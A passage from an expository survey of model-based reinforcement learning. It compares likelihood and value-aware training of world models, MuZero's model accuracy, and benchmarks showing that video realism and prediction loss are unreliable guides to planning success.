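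The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

They tested the procedure on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from their choices were more accurate. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovery still worked because failures were rare on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that can't observe the full state.

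The argument concerns what a versatile agent ends up knowing, not how to train it. An agent trained only for return on enough different goals would also have to learn the dynamics, but likelihood training can learn them from any recorded transitions, without the agent having to practise all those goals. The theorem also implies that a network too small to represent the dynamics accurately can't be good at all of these goals, so it has to specialise. Decision-aware training did best in that situation.

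### What MuZero's model can't evaluate

A model trained through values may be unreliable even within a single task if the planner uses it to evaluate unfamiliar behaviour. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on cart-pole, 30 on the simulated landing task Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared each model's predicted rewards for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned in the environment.

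For the agent's own behaviour, predictions one or a few steps ahead were almost perfect, but the error grew with the number of steps. The error was also larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because it can't recognise a better policy that its model undervalues.

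He and colleagues also tested planning directly. MuZero's tree search normally uses a learned policy to guide it toward promising moves and a value network to score the states where the search stops. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model and ran the search with and without the learned policy.

| Task | Search without suggested moves | Search with suggested moves |
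|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | works partly, far worse than with the true dynamics | better than the learned policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | fails | better than the learned policy alone |
| Breakout | fails | no better than the learned policy alone |

In all three tasks, search without suggestions would have worked better with the true dynamics than with the learned model. The suggestions keep the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is more accurate, so they also protect the agent against model exploitation. He et al. suspect that MuZero's model mainly helps the networks represent values and policies, and helps less by predicting the effects of new plans.

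He et al. trained no agents to predict observations, so their study can't show that such agents would have done better. Any learned model is likely to be worse in unfamiliar situations. He et al. expect that predicting observations would generalise better when data are scarce, because each transition then provides more information to learn from, but they left the comparison to future work.

### Before the first reward

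Likelihood training has the greatest information advantage over value-aware training before the agent has found any reward. Suppose the agent earns a reward only after one particular sequence of ten moves, with four choices for each move. Random moves produce this sequence about once in a million attempts. Until then, every observed reward is 0, and training pulls all the estimated values towards 0. When all values are equal, every model has zero value-aware loss, and the slopes that VaGraM uses as weights are also zero. A likelihood fit can still learn from all ten transitions in every attempt, or about ten million in total.

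The model can also help the agent find the reward. He and colleagues describe exploration methods that give the agent a bonus for reaching situations where the model predicts badly or is uncertain, and others that plan routes to such situations. But the model can never learn to predict a distractor that is pure noise, so a bonus based on prediction error alone may keep the agent watching it forever.

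Wei and colleagues mention a theoretical argument for learning from individual transitions. If a Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every possible model, the observed transitions contain all the information it needs to learn the dynamics and choose the best policy. But the best policy has to account for the agent's remaining uncertainty, which is usually impossible to track in practice. An agent that keeps only the most likely model loses the guarantee that the transitions are enough.

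Combining the two objectives may work better than using either one alone, as it did in Voelcker and colleagues' humanoid tasks and for DRILL's video models.

### Prediction and control in large world models

Large world models have millions or billions of parameters and often produce video. Recent results show that their accuracy is still an unreliable guide to their usefulness, even though they should be less misspecified than a network with a few hidden units.

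*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) trained the same model with three random seeds on the task of pushing a T-shaped block. The prediction losses on held-out data were 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but the planner's success rate ranged from 78% to 92%. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in planning success, though three runs with such close losses are not enough to establish that loss and success are unrelated in general.

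Researchers often judge video-generating models by how realistic the video looks, which may have even less to do with control. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) compared two driving models, Vista and Epona. Vista's video was more realistic, but Epona followed the given driving actions better and stayed reliable for longer. An engineer who chose between them by video quality would therefore pick the wrong one for testing driving software. *WorldArena* (2026) found a similar split among more models. The commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but improved little on measures specific to robots.

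*DexWM-Bench* (2026) used a language model that can interpret video to score video models of dexterous manipulation. Even the model least likely to fail outright at preserving objects and completing new tasks scored only 2.35 and 1.88 on these criteria. The best score for preserving textures was 3.97. Short clips can also hide problems that appear later. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measured video quality in eight-second intervals over 40 seconds and concluded that a model needs a lasting memory of earlier frames to evaluate robot policies reliably.

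*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* explains why a model can predict recordings well and still mislead a planner. In recorded driving, cars nearly always stop at red lights, so a model might predict that the car will stop even when the planned action is to accelerate. The model would then be wrong about that plan despite predicting the recordings very accurately. The paper therefore recommends testing models on different actions from the same starting point, and letting policies act on the model's own predictions.

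The paper also proposes two tests that follow directly from earlier work on objective mismatch. To test policy ranking, evaluators run several policies in both the model and the real environment and check whether they rank in the same order. To test exploitability, they measure how far optimisation drives a policy towards actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. According to the paper, video quality may still be the right measure for a model that only has to produce video, and in some settings it may also correlate with usefulness for control.

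A related test in Reka's *WorldModelGym* measures how much of its normal performance an agent keeps when it sees the model's predictions instead of the real environment. The benchmark's other test, in which the model must pick the best of several action sequences, covers more than 100 tasks from collections such as Atari and Meta-World, according to API Evangelist's *World Model Gym* (2026).

### When prediction error is a good guide

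Some of the apparent conflict comes from measuring prediction error under the wrong conditions. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) points out that researchers often test a model by letting it predict many steps without correction, while a robot receives new measurements much more often. In the earlier example of compounding error, with a growth factor of 1.1, the error in the pole's angle reached 1.16 radians after 50 steps. If a measurement resets the error every ten steps, it never exceeds 0.016 radians.

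*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) compares several methods for estimating the state of a simulated two-wheeled robot under 24 combinations of sensor conditions. In 18 of the 24 cases, the method with the lowest error when predicting 20 steps without measurements was not the one with the best tracking performance. Calculating the error with measurements arriving as they did in the recordings reduced the mismatches to five. Prediction error was thus a fairly good guide to choosing a method once the test matched the way the robot used its predictions.

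What the model predicts also matters. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared video models that work on different compressed representations of the images. Two representations were trained to be predictable over time, and the third only to reconstruct each image. The researchers used each model to estimate the success of three robot policies. The correlation between these estimates and the policies' real-world success was 0.69 and 0.66 for the predictable representations and 0.61 for the third. The difference is small and comes from a single training run, although it was larger when the models generated video in fewer steps.

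Hansen and Wang reduced their large model's failures by balancing its training data, which supports accurate prediction in another way. A value-aware loss can't replace missing data, so at this scale the best remedy for some harmful errors may be to train the model for ordinary prediction on better-chosen data.

### Camera images and distractors

Camera images are the hardest case for aiming at accuracy because most of what they show may be irrelevant. He and colleagues note that predicting images requires large, carefully designed networks and uses much of their capacity on irrelevant detail. Predicting a compressed representation avoids some of this. The representation can leave out the random flutter of leaves, for example, which is unpredictable. But accurate prediction doesn't require it to leave out a distractor that is easy to predict, such as a cloud drifting steadily across the sky.

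Wei and colleagues point to two other approaches. One groups states that lead to the same rewards and equivalent next states, so two images that differ only in the leaves count as the same state. This requires informative rewards, so it may work poorly where value-aware losses do. The other learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Leaves don't help with this, so the representation can drop them, but it might also drop a traffic light, which the car doesn't control but must obey.

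Experiments with large models have confirmed some of the findings from small tasks. Lower prediction error or better video doesn't reliably mean better control, and in DRILL's simulated experiments, training for success improved a video model with 7 billion parameters. But DRILL's advantage grew with model size, so the original finding about capacity has not carried over in the same form. The most extreme result, that a model can predict worse than an untrained network and still lead to perfect decisions, has been shown only on cart-pole.

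Other questions appear untested at this scale. The cart-pole and Hopper experiments added distractors a few at a time and measured the effect on return, but the evaluations of large video models described here did not. DRILL's experiments did not show whether a video model trained for one policy's success is still useful when the task changes. There is also little evidence from physical robots. *WorldArena 2.0* describes existing benchmarks as largely limited to vision, offline uses and simulators.
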